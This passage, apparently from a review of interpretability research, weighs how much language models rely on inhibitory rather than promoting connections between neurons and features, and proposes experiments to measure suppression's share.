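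The researchers name 23 of these neurons, and 13 of the names end in a minus sign. The sign indicates which pole of the neuron is active, not whether the neuron inhibits anything. One of the 13 promotes state capitals, and changing its strength can switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Counting minus signs would suggest that over half of the neurons are inhibitory, although all 23 contribute positively to the total.

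Arora and colleagues rank connections between neurons by size, so negative connections can be included and could be counted. They also cite weight-sparse transformers, which researchers train with few non-zero weights to make circuits easier to interpret. Those models would be a natural place to start counting, but no count seems to exist for them either.

Kaneko and colleagues come close to comparing suppression with promotion. They calculate the signed weights between features in neighbouring layers of eight language models, but then take absolute values because they want to know how concentrated the connections are, not whether they promote or inhibit.

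The sign of a connection's score is sometimes uncertain. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated connection scores on ten random resamples of the same data. The sign varied between resamples for 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 on the name task and 6.5% in Qwen on the multiple-choice task. Discarding connections with inconsistent scores improved CPR for both models but made CMD much worse on the name task, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen. The discarded connections may therefore matter to the model's behaviour, although the filter might also have left too few connections to fill the larger circuits.

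The only large count of signed effects between features comes from biology. Kendiukhov found 96,892 strong effects in four experiments that removed features from two models of gene activity. Effects in which the later feature rose, which suggest inhibition, made up about 20% of the total in two experiments with Geneformer on cells from one cancer cell line, 11% with Geneformer on cells from many tissues, and 35% with the other model, scGPT, on the same mixed tissues. The share therefore varied threefold even under one definition. Each experiment also covered only 90 to 120 source features, so these results can't be used as an estimate for language models.

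### Measuring what a model would lose

A more informative comparison would weight each connection by its effect on the model's predictions. In the study of interference in a one-layer transformer, which did this, negative weights accounted for about 31% of the total effect. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of suppression's share, but it depends partly on a reference point, because adding the same number to all the weights from one token to the possible next tokens would change the share without changing any prediction. Weights that lead to features can't be shifted this way, so a separate figure for them would be easier to interpret.

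Researchers can also change what a model is able to learn, as they did when they allowed negative weights in a Backpack model. A more relevant experiment here would be the reverse, training a transformer whose heads and neurons can't subtract and measuring how much larger it has to be to predict text as well as an ordinary one. The extra size would show how much a model gains from subtraction, though a trained model might still use subtraction where it doesn't need to.

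One could weaken all the negative connections between features in an existing model by a small amount, such as 10%, and measure the rise in loss, then weaken the positive connections by the same total amount and compare. The calculation would have to include currently inactive features, since weakening their inhibitors may activate them. One should also first merge pairs of features that are opposite ends of one axis. Small changes would keep the model close to its normal state and limit self-repair.

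The relative weight of suppression and promotion probably varies by task, since the evidence for suppression is stronger for lists than for negation, and by layer, since depletion neurons in newer models are more common near the end of the network. Inhibition could therefore play a modest role on average over ordinary text even if some tasks depended on it almost entirely.
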